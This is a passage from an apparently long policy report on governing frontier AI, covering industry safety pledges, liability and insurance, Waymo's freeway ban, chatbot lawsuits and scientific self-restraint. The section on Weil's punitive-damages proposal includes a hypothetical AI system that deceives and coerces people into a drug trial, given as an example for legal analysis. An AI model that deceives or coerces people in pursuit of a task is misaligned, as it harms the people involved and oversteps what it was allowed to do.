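The newer commitments set dates, which the 2023 ones lacked, so a broken promise is easier to notice. But a company can meet the auditing deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, because there is no deadline for finishing the audit. It is also unclear who is qualified to do the work. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had argued that wider outside review of its risk reports was not yet feasible because there were no well-established organisations to do it.

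The two older programmes help in judging the Accord's design.

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | The 2026 Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Each company checks itself | Visiting inspectors, every two years | An internal team and an auditor that the company hires |
| Who sees the results | The trade association | All the utility chiefs, and the regulator if problems are serious | A committee of the company's own board |
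| What a poor performer risks | Gentle pressure | Embarrassment before its peers, higher premiums, a shutdown order | No stated penalty |

The Accord is stronger than the original Responsible Care because it uses outside auditors, and its six signatories are few enough for peer pressure to work. They have also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. They lack INPO's shared grades, its link to insurance and the backing of a regulator with clear legal powers, although by 2026 the US government had begun to control some model releases in practice. Oil companies were wary of setting up a body like INPO because inspectors from rival firms might learn trade secrets, and AI companies have at least as much to protect.

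### When companies ask for laws

If the externality and the race are real, a company that would like to be more careful should want a law that binds its competitors too, so that it could take precautions without falling behind. Several AI leaders asked for something like this in 2026. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call. When Amodei signed the Accord later that month, he told reporters it was only "a start". In November his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block dangerous training. It also suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

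Companies do not usually ask to be regulated. The American oil industry's trade association resisted compulsory safety management systems for years, and the rule came only after the 2010 blowout in the Gulf of Mexico, almost two decades after Britain adopted a similar approach. AI companies' requests for regulation are therefore some evidence that their leaders feel trapped by competition, as the race model implies.

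David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, has a different explanation. He had welcomed the Accord as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility", but he called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the firms it is supposed to control. A large company can afford lawyers, auditors and test laboratories that a new competitor can't, so strict rules may protect the companies that asked for them. Agreement among rivals doesn't rule this out, because four leading companies could all gain from a rule that kept a fifth one out.

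The better reply is to look at which companies a particular rule would burden. A waiting period before using a much stronger model would burden the leading companies, since they have the strongest models, and not the newcomers. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic says that whoever decides which developers must prove their systems safe should try to spare small developers unnecessary work. Sacks's suspicion would look much more plausible if the final law required the same paperwork from everyone or let the largest companies write the tests.

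Companies also risk very little by asking for regulation until a bill might pass. Williams and Freund agree with Anthropic that the collective action problem is real, but they think the company has done less to obtain binding rules than its own argument implies it should.

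## What courts, insurers and existing regulators do without new laws

AI companies already face some binding rules. Anyone they injure can sue them, their insurers can set conditions, and an agency that regulates cars or medicines keeps its powers when the product contains AI. If these pressures were strong enough, AI would not need new laws or a campaign for them.

### How liability is meant to work

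A product harms somebody, the victim sues, and a court orders the maker to pay damages equal to the harm. Other companies expect the same treatment, so they take any precaution that costs less than the damages it is likely to save them. Most of the effect comes from this expectation, which turns an externality into a cost the company bears.

In most American cases the victim has to prove negligence, meaning the company failed to take reasonable care. For a few unusually dangerous activities, courts apply strict liability, and the company pays even if it was careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of a neighbour's pet tiger and rubble from a dynamite blast, and he wants the same rule for frontier AI.

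Liability insurance makes companies pay for risk before any harm occurs, because they pay premiums every year and insurers charge more when they expect more claims. Insurers can also inspect a company, demand safety measures or refuse to cover it. But insurance also creates moral hazard, meaning that a company has less reason to be careful when someone else will pay.

Which effect is larger depends on the case. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) concludes that insurers can do the most good with catastrophes that harm third parties, because customers already punish companies for everyday faults. Trout works for a firm that insures AI, so he has an interest in the subject. He thinks the kind of insurance that would make frontier AI much safer is unlikely to appear by default, and he wants governments to require it.

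### Harms too large to pay for

Damages deter a company only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a 1% risk of an accident that would cost $100 billion, and a precaution costing $150 million would remove the risk. The expected loss to society is $1 billion, so the precaution is a bargain. But the company can lose no more than it owns, even if a court holds it responsible for every dollar. The precaution therefore saves it only

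0.01 × $10 billion = $100 million,

and it declines. An accident ten times worse would not change its mind, because it would still have only $10 billion to lose. Economists call such a company judgment-proof, a problem that Steven Shavell analysed in the 1980s.

Compulsory insurance helps up to a point. If the company had to carry $20 billion of cover, a fair premium for this risk would be $200 million. An insurer that could check the precaution would drop that premium once the precaution was in place, so the precaution would pay for itself. A precaution costing $500 million would still not pay for itself, although society would gain from it too.

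Trout thinks commercial insurers could offer one company at most about $20 billion of cover, so a law could not simply require more. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) similarly estimates that losses in the low tens of billions would strain private insurers, and that an event like the collapse of critical infrastructure would be almost uninsurable.

The largest developers could survive a $20 billion bill. When Trout wrote, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and only the smaller start-ups looked likely to go bankrupt. But Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from larger disasters, for which nobody could compensate the victims.

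Victims also have to connect the harm to the company. To prove negligence, they must identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the harm. Weil points out in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that not building the system does not count as one. If nobody knows how to make a very capable model reliable, there may be no such precaution.

Other harms are too indirect for courts to hold everyone who contributed liable. In Weil's example, Meta publishes a model, Chinese developers learn from it, and OpenAI hurries to stay ahead and releases something dangerous. Weil thinks no court could plausibly make Meta pay. And if an AI system killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue or to hear the case.

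### Making companies pay for near misses

Since nobody can collect damages after the worst disasters, Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes to collect them beforehand, when a smaller accident reveals the danger. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and, short of volunteers, deceives and coerces people into taking part. A hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that deploying this system carried a 0.2% risk of an uninsurable catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected cost of that risk is

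0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion,

so each victim would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000. Weil would also make developers carry insurance that rises with the dangerous abilities of their models. A developer that could neither find an affordable policy nor raise enough capital to insure itself could not deploy the system.

American law does not work this way. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, judges are reluctant to award many times the actual harm (here it would be 200 times), and there is no precedent for making a company pay damages for a disaster that did not happen. Weil thinks state courts have the power to change this but that legislation is more likely to succeed, and only legislation could create the insurance requirement.

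The main objection is that the jury has to estimate the 0.2%. If it settled on 0.02%, the punitive award would be $200 million, and at 2% it would be $20 billion. Informed people disagree about AI risks by at least that much. Weil replies that a regulator has to make the same estimate when deciding how strict to be, but earlier and without a failed system to examine. That is a good answer to people who prefer licensing, but it doesn't make the jury's estimate more reliable.

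I would worry more about a limit that Weil concedes, which is that his scheme needs near misses.

 

If a dangerous system causes no small accident first, there is nothing to sue over. Companies might also learn to prevent the small, embarrassing failures without reducing the larger danger. To discourage this, Weil would base the award on whether the precaution the company skipped would have reduced both the small failures and the larger danger.

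### What happened with nuclear power

Insurers have faced a technology with catastrophic risks before. The US Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954. Three years later a government study estimated that the worst accident at a fairly small reactor could kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and destroy $7 billion of property. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Judges as Statesmen* (1978), insurers would offer no more than $60 million of cover per plant, less than 1% of the estimated property damage.

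Electricity companies and their suppliers would not take on the rest of the risk. Chief Justice Warren Burger, in the Supreme Court's 1978 *Duke Power* decision, described their "categorical unwillingness" to take part unless the law limited their liability. Congress set a limit in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Operators bought the $60 million of private insurance, the government promised another $500 million, and nobody owed victims anything beyond the total of $560 million, which was 8% of the study's figure for property damage.

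The industry gradually took over the government's share. Under a 1975 amendment, if one reactor had a serious accident, the owners of all the large reactors had to contribute up to $5 million for each one they ran. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission dates the end of the federal share for large reactors to November 1982, when the 80th received its licence:

80 × $5 million + $160 million of insurance = $560 million.

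By 2025 the total had grown to more than $16 billion, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Congress would have to approve any payment above that, and the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) notes that the law doesn't say where the money would come from.

Once the law had brought insurers into nuclear power, they seem to have judged the danger well. Trout cites a 1981 study that used their premiums to infer how often they expected serious damage to a reactor core. It arrived at about once in 400 years of running a reactor, whereas the latest government-commissioned estimate was once in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual accidents found that the insurers' estimate was more accurate.

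Insurers did much worse with terrorism. Before the September 2001 attacks, American insurers typically covered it in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, after which they excluded terrorism or raised their prices steeply. Trout argues that insurers can price a danger they recognise, even with little data, but not one they haven't thought of.

Trout's earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), recommends adapting the nuclear system of strict but capped liability and compulsory insurance for AI. He argues that a cap weakens deterrence only slightly if it is set well above what developers could pay anyway. Weil rejects the comparison because, he argues, engineers know how to make a reactor safe but nobody knows how to do this for arbitrarily capable AI. He therefore wants developers to carry the whole risk.

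The Supreme Court's reasoning also applies poorly to AI. The Court rejected the claim that the liability cap would make operators careless, partly because every nuclear plant still had to pass a detailed licensing review. A frontier AI developer with capped liability would face no equivalent review.

### Lawsuits and insurance for AI so far

The best-known lawsuits against chatbot makers concern suicide and self-harm. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother sued the company behind Character.AI over the February 2024 death of her 14-year-old son. A federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed in May 2025. That autumn the company said it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026, the company and Google agreed to settle this and several similar cases.

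The threat of damages probably contributed to that change, although legislators and regulators were pressing the company too. The settlement came almost two years after the death, and because there was no trial, other companies did not learn what a jury would have decided.

OpenAI faces a growing number of claims. In October 2026 the campaign group Tech Justice Law filed three more, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Other claims concern medical advice. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a case in which parents allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for their daughter to come off the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a Florida pastor's claim that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism.

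These are allegations, and the families may struggle to prove causation. But each case has an identifiable victim, a known product and usually a written record of the conversation. If a terrorist started an epidemic with a model's help, the victims' families might never learn which model it was.

Insurers are deciding how much AI risk to cover. In 2025 brokers generally expected existing policies to pay for most of the AI harms seen so far, largely because the policies didn't mention AI. Insurers call this unstated coverage "silent AI", and some have begun to remove it. In late 2025 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, was preparing exclusions for generative AI. A few insurers instead sell policies that explicitly cover AI risks.

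*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) sorts AI risks into those that insurers cover explicitly, cover because the policy doesn't mention them, exclude, or cannot cover by conventional means. A risk can fall into the last group because its losses are not independent. An insurer can pay for one customer's fire out of the premiums of many others, but a flaw in a widely used model could hit thousands of customers on the same day. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over how to define an "AI incident" that insurance would cover.

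Existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and they limit the payment for any single claim. Trout concludes that the economy is largely uninsured against catastrophic risks from advanced AI. These exclusions do little to make AI safer, because a developer that cannot find insurance can still release its model. That would change if the law required insurance, as it does for nuclear reactors.

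### Why California could stop Waymo's cars

Existing regulators have been most effective with driverless cars. In November 2026, three cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near San Francisco. Another appeared to try to get around highway patrol officers holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the ban will last until the company shows it has fixed the problem.

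Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere, although the order applied only in California. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five affected areas, including Los Angeles and Miami.

The DMV acted before anyone was hurt. Waymo told Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, that the Highway 101 incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. Waymo's own published safety analyses have also found that its cars have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. But an average over all its driving is weak evidence about the danger to a road crew when a car enters a closed lane, so the ban is compatible with those statistics.

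After Waymo's cars entered construction zones in May, the DMV imposed restrictions and the company recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles. The problem returned, but the DMV could then follow its modest first response with a stronger one.

The DMV could do this because Waymo needs its permission to operate. It did not have to win a lawsuit or prove negligence, and it could remove freeways from the permit while leaving city streets alone. The failures were also easy to see because they happened on public roads, in cars that anyone could identify. Even a serious crash would have harmed a limited number of people.

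Little of this exists for general-purpose models. No American agency issues permits for them, although by 2026 the federal government had in practice begun to hold back some releases. The same model may give medical advice, write software and help a criminal, so each existing agency is responsible for only part of what it does. A dangerous ability can go unnoticed until somebody uses it. Once a developer has published a model's weights, or a thief has copied them, nobody can recall the model.

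### Is existing law enough?

The policy analyst Adam Thierer prominently defends the view that existing law can handle most of AI's problems. In its strongest form, the argument is that fraud, discrimination and the sale of dangerous products are already illegal, whatever technology a company uses. Agencies that know medicine or aviation are better placed to judge AI in those fields than a new agency that would have to learn every field. Courts and recalls deal with harms that have occurred, while rules written in advance rest on guesses. Such rules may also block benefits nobody foresaw, and they tend to favour large companies that can afford to comply. Legislators can fill gaps in existing law as experience reveals them.

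The record supports this view for bounded harms. Chatbot makers face injury claims under ordinary negligence and product liability law. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated books, under copyright law that long predates chatbots. Waymo lost access to freeways without any new statute.

The law that stopped Waymo was once a new law about AI. In 2012, California's legislature told the DMV to regulate driverless cars, years before the public could hail one. If the legislature had waited for the first serious accident, the DMV might have had no permit to restrict. The case is good evidence that an agency can act quickly once it has the power, but weaker evidence that agencies get that power without deliberate intervention.

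The argument is much weaker for catastrophic harm, because it relies on learning from injuries and compensating people for them. A society can absorb a few robotaxi failures while it improves the rules, but it might not get the chance to do so after an engineered pandemic. Thierer's side can answer that such disasters are too speculative to justify burdening a useful technology now. That may be right, but existing law would still be a poor defence against them if they turned out to be likely.

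Weil and Trout have more faith in liability and insurance than most people who worry about catastrophic AI, but both want legislators to act first.

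## What scientists and universities do on their own

Courts mostly act after someone has been harmed, and insurers can't price a danger they haven't thought of. Researchers can sometimes see a danger years earlier because they are creating it. In a few fields, they have held back work that worried them before any law required them to.

Scientific self-regulation usually starts when a few researchers notice a hazard in their own or a colleague's experiments and persuade the rest of the field to postpone certain work. Their agreement is fragile, since anyone who breaks it may get the credit for a discovery. But scientists need money and somewhere to publish, so funders and journals can punish violators by turning them away. Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and security at King's College London, told Zadeh in *The Doomsday Organism* that funders and publishers are "the real levers of scientific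 careers".

These measures work best when few laboratories can do the dangerous work, when they all rely on the same funders or journals, and when nobody expects to make much money from it soon. Fear of clumsy legislation can also encourage scientists to act before lawmakers do.

### Szilárd and the fission papers

The Hungarian physicist Leó Szilárd, a refugee from the Nazis living in England, began thinking about nuclear chain reactions in 1933. If a particle could make an atom release two more particles of the same kind, each of those might set off another atom, and so on. He patented the idea in 1934 and in 1936 persuaded the British Admiralty to keep the patent secret. Other scientists showed little interest for at least five years, according to AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016). Their lack of interest was partly justified, because the mechanisms Szilárd was considering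 at the time would not have worked.

That changed in January 1939, when physicists learned that a uranium atom splits when a neutron hits it. If each split released more than one new neutron, a chain reaction might follow. Szilárd, who had moved to New York, wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject. The historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, pieced together what happened from private papers and interviews. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, first answered "Nuts!" He thought a bomb unlikely and secrecy bad for science, but in March he agreed to go along with the majority and delay a paper.

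Szilárd's plan took account of scientists' wish for credit. Laboratories would still send their papers to journals, which would record the date they arrived but not print them, and physicists in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists promised support, and a rival group in Washington agreed to hold back future papers. Niels Bohr joined despite his doubts. The editor of the *Physical Review*, who handled nearly every important physics paper in the United States, also joined.

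Frédéric Joliot, in Paris, refused Szilárd's request for secrecy. His team had already published its finding that fission releases neutrons. He believed in open science, and he expected somebody else to publish if he didn't, which could cost him the funding he needed for nuclear power research. The request also looked like the private project of a few refugees, since Fermi had written to him two days after Szilárd's first letter without mentioning secrecy. On 22 April 1939 *Nature* published the French team's estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons. The article convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility, and scientists in both Germany and Britain alerted their governments. Columbia gave up on secrecy and published too.

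The secrecy campaign succeeded only after the war had begun. In April 1940 the American government still would do nothing, and an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves. Szilárd withheld his calculations for a nuclear reactor. He also asked Fermi to hide a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper, but he kept the result secret when a senior colleague asked. Louis Turner of Princeton held back a paper without realising that it described the easiest route to a bomb.

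Then in June, two Berkeley physicists published the first step of the same route because they hadn't seen its connection with fission. The protests helped Gregory Breit, a physicist on a National Academy of Sciences committee, win over journal editors. Within weeks, his committee was screening every American paper on fission without government involvement.

The secrecy may have mattered a lot. Later in 1940, German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons. They turned to a rare form of hydrogen instead, but never got enough of it. They could have corrected their mistake with Fermi's figure, though nobody can know whether Germany would then have built a reactor. The secrecy also had a downside, because Britain dismissed carbon too.

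Szilárd had proposed an arrangement of this kind in 1935, and had predicted that action would seem "premature" until it was too late. He was only partly wrong, since the arrangement came about five years later, after a world war had begun and France had been defeated. He campaigned to control a danger when hardly anyone else was interested, which is closer to deliberate intervention than to the ordinary working of science.

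### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a relative of the bacteria that live in the human gut. He put the experiment off after colleagues objected. In July 1974 Berg and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the most worrying experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied.

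About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what should replace the pause. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated risk. Researchers could do the safest experiments in an ordinary laboratory, while riskier ones needed sealed rooms and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. A few experiments remained off limits. In June 1976, less than two years after the request for a voluntary pause, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, made similar guidelines a condition of its funding, although nobody had been hurt.

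The NIH began relaxing its rules in 1979, as evidence accumulated that the standard laboratory bacteria were much less dangerous than people had feared. By the early 1980s, most experiments needed few special precautions. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the 1974 letter but came to think the alarm was foolish. Zadeh recounts that Watson said he would sooner eat the altered bacteria than let a neighbour's dog lick him. His complaint about lost time is fair, but the scientists could not have known in 1974 how dangerous the bacteria were. As the evidence came in, the NIH could loosen its guidelines without asking Congress to repeal a law.

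A more serious criticism is that scientists made the decisions themselves. The organisers limited the meeting to laboratory safety and left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Many participants also wanted to avoid outside regulation. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had imposed the pause and lifted it. Congress considered several bills in 1977 but passed none, so the guidelines still bound only laboratories with federal funding. Companies followed them by choice.

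That gap didn't matter much when hardly any companies did such work. The astronomer Martin Rees later argued that a voluntary consensus would be far harder to reach now, because the field is much larger and commercial competition is more intense.

### The gene-edited babies

At an international summit in Washington in December 2015, the organisers declared that it would be irresponsible to create gene-edited babies until the safety questions were settled and society broadly agreed. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in the hope of making them resistant to HIV. According to Zadeh, he expected a Nobel Prize. A court later sentenced him to three years in prison and gave two colleagues shorter sentences.

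No funder or journal could enforce the gene-editing summit's statement and stop He Jiankui. The editing tools were cheap, he recruited the couples himself, and a journal would have seen the work only after the births. Several foreign scientists knew something of his plans, but none made them public. A Chinese court punished him only after the babies had been born.

One breach doesn't prove that the consensus was useless, because nobody can count the researchers it discouraged. Whether an imperfect consensus is good enough depends on how much harm one defector can do. A defector in this field affected a few children and their families, but if a forbidden experiment could start a pandemic, a single defector might be enough to cause one.

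### The warning about mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of hands, but life on Earth almost always uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the opposite forms. Immune systems might not recognise it, and the viruses and other organisms that normally kill bacteria might not be able to harm it, so it could infect people, animals and plants with little to stop it. Nobody has made one, and most experts think it would take another 10 to 30 years.

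On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should make mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence showed them to be safe, and published a 299-page technical report the same day. Some of the scientists had been leading the effort to build such organisms, according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota had shared about $4 million in grants from the US National Science Foundation for this work.

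Other scientists and then funders responded within months. By April 2025, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had endorsed a call for controls to prevent the creation of mirror life. Several American funders announced they would not pay for attempts to create it, and a UNESCO committee recommended a worldwide moratorium, according to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026). The British government's research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, suggested starting with a code of conduct and voluntary pledges, which could prepare the way for stronger government action.

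In July 2026, a United States Government (2026) policy on high-risk biological research prohibited, in one line of a footnote, federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms. Scientists who fail to report forbidden work can lose their grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years. Like the NIH guidelines fifty years earlier, the policy mostly does not cover privately funded work, and stopping that work would take a new law. No government had passed one by September, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). In comments that Huxiu republished, Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls on dangerous pathogens, said that the policy as a whole was so uncertain in practice that it could turn out too loose or too strict.

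The funding ban came 19 months after the warning, slightly faster than the NIH guidelines, which came 23 months after Berg's letter. But banning the creation of a mirror organism is easy, because hardly anyone now wants to make one. It is harder to decide whether to forbid the steps towards it. A mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, could make valuable new drugs much easier to produce but would bring mirror life much closer. Ting Zhu, of Westlake University in China, has worked towards one for a decade and warns against hasty bans.

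Some biologists doubt that mirror organisms would be dangerous. Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas expects a mirror organism to do badly because it would face well-adapted competitors and be surrounded by food it can't digest. He told Zadeh that acting 25 years early might prevent discoveries nobody can foresee. Biosecurity researchers have proposed safe experiments to test whether immune systems would detect mirror bacteria, and the results could settle part of the disagreement.

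The origins of the warning also bear on whether science governs itself by default. Scientists pointed out in 1992 that mirror organisms would be immune to attack from normal life, yet research funders in the United States, China and Europe later supported work toward making them. Then someone on the biosecurity team at Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, suggested looking into the risk. In 2019 the foundation began funding Kevin Esvelt's biosecurity research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which included mirror life, according to Ornes in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. The National Science Foundation awarded the grants for building mirror cells that same year.

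Coefficient Giving also supports the organisation that investigated the danger and raised the alarm. The scientists made the warning credible, since several were giving up their own projects. But they might not have examined the question so soon if nobody had funded the investigation.

### How much AI research is about safety

AI researchers have also begun to study the dangers of what they build. Georgetown University found that only about 2% of AI papers published from 2017 to 2022 dealt with safety, as reported in DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024). A newer count used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at the three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Based on titles and abstracts, the model classified 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as work on AI safety.

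| Year | Safety share | Safety papers | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The boundary between safety and neighbouring subjects such as fairness is fuzzy, and much safety research never goes to a conference. The two counts also can't be compared directly, because Georgetown's covers AI publications of every kind. Still, a 25-fold rise in the share at the same three conferences is too large for classification errors to explain.

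Information about who paid for the research is less complete. Open Philanthropy is acknowledged in 120 of the safety papers, more than any other philanthropic funder. The Long-Term Future Fund is next, with 10. About 600 papers in all have a confirmed link to an organisation or funder on a list of those dedicated to safety. The list leaves out most ordinary university and government funding, so it can't be used to work out who paid for the rest.

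Five of the nine safety papers had such a link in 2019, compared with 150 of the 954 that could be checked (16%) in 2026. Most of the growth has therefore come from researchers outside the organisations that campaigners and worried donors built. This is some of the best evidence in this area for governance by default, but it is not conclusive, because many newcomers work on problems that those organisations first made respectable, and nobody knows how many would have entered the field without them.

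Researchers also cover the subjects unevenly. There are 657 papers on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and 457 on training models to behave as intended. Only nine are on control (preventing a model from doing damage even if it can't be trusted), and three are on biological risks. Researchers who follow their own interests will not necessarily study the dangers that governments most need to understand.

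### What academics can see of frontier models

University researchers can't stop frontier AI development by ending their own experiments, as mirror-cell researchers could in their field. Companies now make more than 90% of notable AI models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. They increasingly withhold training code, dataset sizes and parameter counts, and the most capable systems are the least transparent.

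Computing power is another obstacle. The computing power behind notable models has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If a university doubled its own every year, its power relative to the industry's would fall after three years to

(2 / 3.3)³ ≈ 0.22,

or 22% of what it was at the start. In January 2024 the US National Science Foundation launched a pilot programme to share computing resources with academics, but part of what it offered came from companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft.

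Academics can still do useful work with much less. They can examine models whose weights are public, and they can test closed ones through the same paid services other customers use. They can find many faults this way, but they usually can't establish how a company trained a closed model or what an unreleased model can do.

### The International AI Safety Report

Academics have had more influence on governments by summarising evidence for them. After the first AI safety summit in November 2023, the British government commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report, which reviews research on what advanced AI can do and the risks it creates. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and a pioneer of modern neural networks, chairs the report and has final responsibility for its content. About a hundred experts contribute, and some 30 countries nominate members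 of its advisory panel. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

The closest model for Bengio's report is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, but governments approve that panel's summaries line by line. The governments that support Bengio's report do not have to agree with it, which lets the experts write more freely but also makes their findings easier for governments to ignore. The report makes no policy recommendations, but it describes the "evidence dilemma" policymakers face in choosing between acting on thin evidence and waiting too long.

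AI was changing too fast for a yearly report, so the team issued two shorter updates in the autumn of 2025. The report also depends on governments to survive, since a summit created it and the British science ministry runs its secretariat. It shows what academics will contribute when somebody asks them and pays for the administration.

### Could AI researchers do what the biologists did?

Frontier AI meets one of the conditions for scientific restraint well, because only a few companies build the most capable models. A small number of people could in principle agree to stop, as the fission physicists did.

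The other conditions do not hold for AI companies. The companies get their money from investors and customers, so no research funder can impose terms on them as the NIH did on biologists. Journals and conferences have little power over them either. In 2020 NeurIPS began asking authors to discuss the possible harms of their work, but a company can release a model without publishing a paper. Commercial pressure is far stronger than in any of the earlier cases. Joliot worried about losing research money to a rival laboratory, whereas an AI company that stops may lose a market worth many billions of dollars.

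For these reasons, a new Asilomar attended only by professors would change little. Even if every academic agreed to stop dangerous work, the companies could carry on. The companies' researchers are best placed to copy Szilárd, but they would have to withhold work that their employers own.

The strongest argument for academia's role is that other kinds of governance need evidence from people with no financial stake in the results. Regulators can't limit a dangerous ability until someone knows how to measure it, and insurers can't reward untested safeguards. Measurement was also a problem for Anthropic's promise to pause, because the company's biological tests gave ambiguous results. University researchers also did much of the work that exposed the weakness of Responsible Care and the uneven record on the White House commitments.

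But the study of Responsible Care relied on emissions reports that the law required. No comparable requirement covers most of what happens inside an AI company, and Stanford HAI found that developers' transparency fell in 2025 after improving the year before. Independent scientists can test a company's safety claims only as far as the company gives them access, unless a government requires it to give more.

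## How accidents and warnings lead to laws

Governments often impose new duties on an industry after a disaster. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) says scholars commonly describe a sequence in which a tragedy outrages the public and elected officials respond with a law. If AI follows this pattern, nobody needs to campaign for rules in advance, because legislators will write them after the first serious accidents.

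The pattern is real, but many disasters change nothing, and the laws that do follow a disaster vary a great deal in quality.

### Why some disasters change policy

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known explanation in 1984. He described three largely independent streams of activity in government. The problem stream contains the issues competing for officials' attention. In the policy stream, specialists work out proposals and promote them. The politics stream consists of election results, pressure from interest groups and the national mood. A major new law becomes likely when all three come together in a "window of opportunity".

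Kingdon thought that policy solutions often exist before officials notice the problems they are used to solve. He built on an older theory of organisations that described "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer", as quoted in Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026). Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that attention tends to move to another problem before anyone can work out options from scratch, so a solution may have to exist beforehand. Most windows for policy change close before anyone has used them.

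Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for a crisis that pushes a problem up the agenda. Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, defined the term precisely enough to measure such events. By his definition, a focusing event is sudden and fairly rare. It does harm, or reveals that greater harm is possible, and the harm affects a particular place or group. The public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time. He calls these events "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell in advance how much effect one will have.

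Birkland's *After Disaster* compares the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Earthquakes and hurricanes do similar damage, but they led to different debates in Congress. Seismologists and engineers had organised around earthquake safety, so after an earthquake they argued for research and stronger buildings. Hurricanes had no comparable group of experts, and Congress mostly discussed relief for victims. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 ended a long deadlock and led to the Oil Pollution Act a year later. People could see the oil and knew whose ship had spilled it. The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island had less effect on legislation, partly because the damage was invisible and two well-organised camps disagreed about what the accident meant.

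A disaster therefore improves safety most when informed people are ready to explain it and broadly agree on the remedy. School shootings in the United States get enormous attention but seldom change policy, because each side uses the attention to promote its own account of the problem. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, also report that a single event rarely creates an opportunity to change policy. More often, the opportunity comes from accumulated experience of the same problem over several events. They add that a new law doesn't prove that people have learned from a disaster, since many such laws only increase funding for existing programmes.

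### Steamboat boilers

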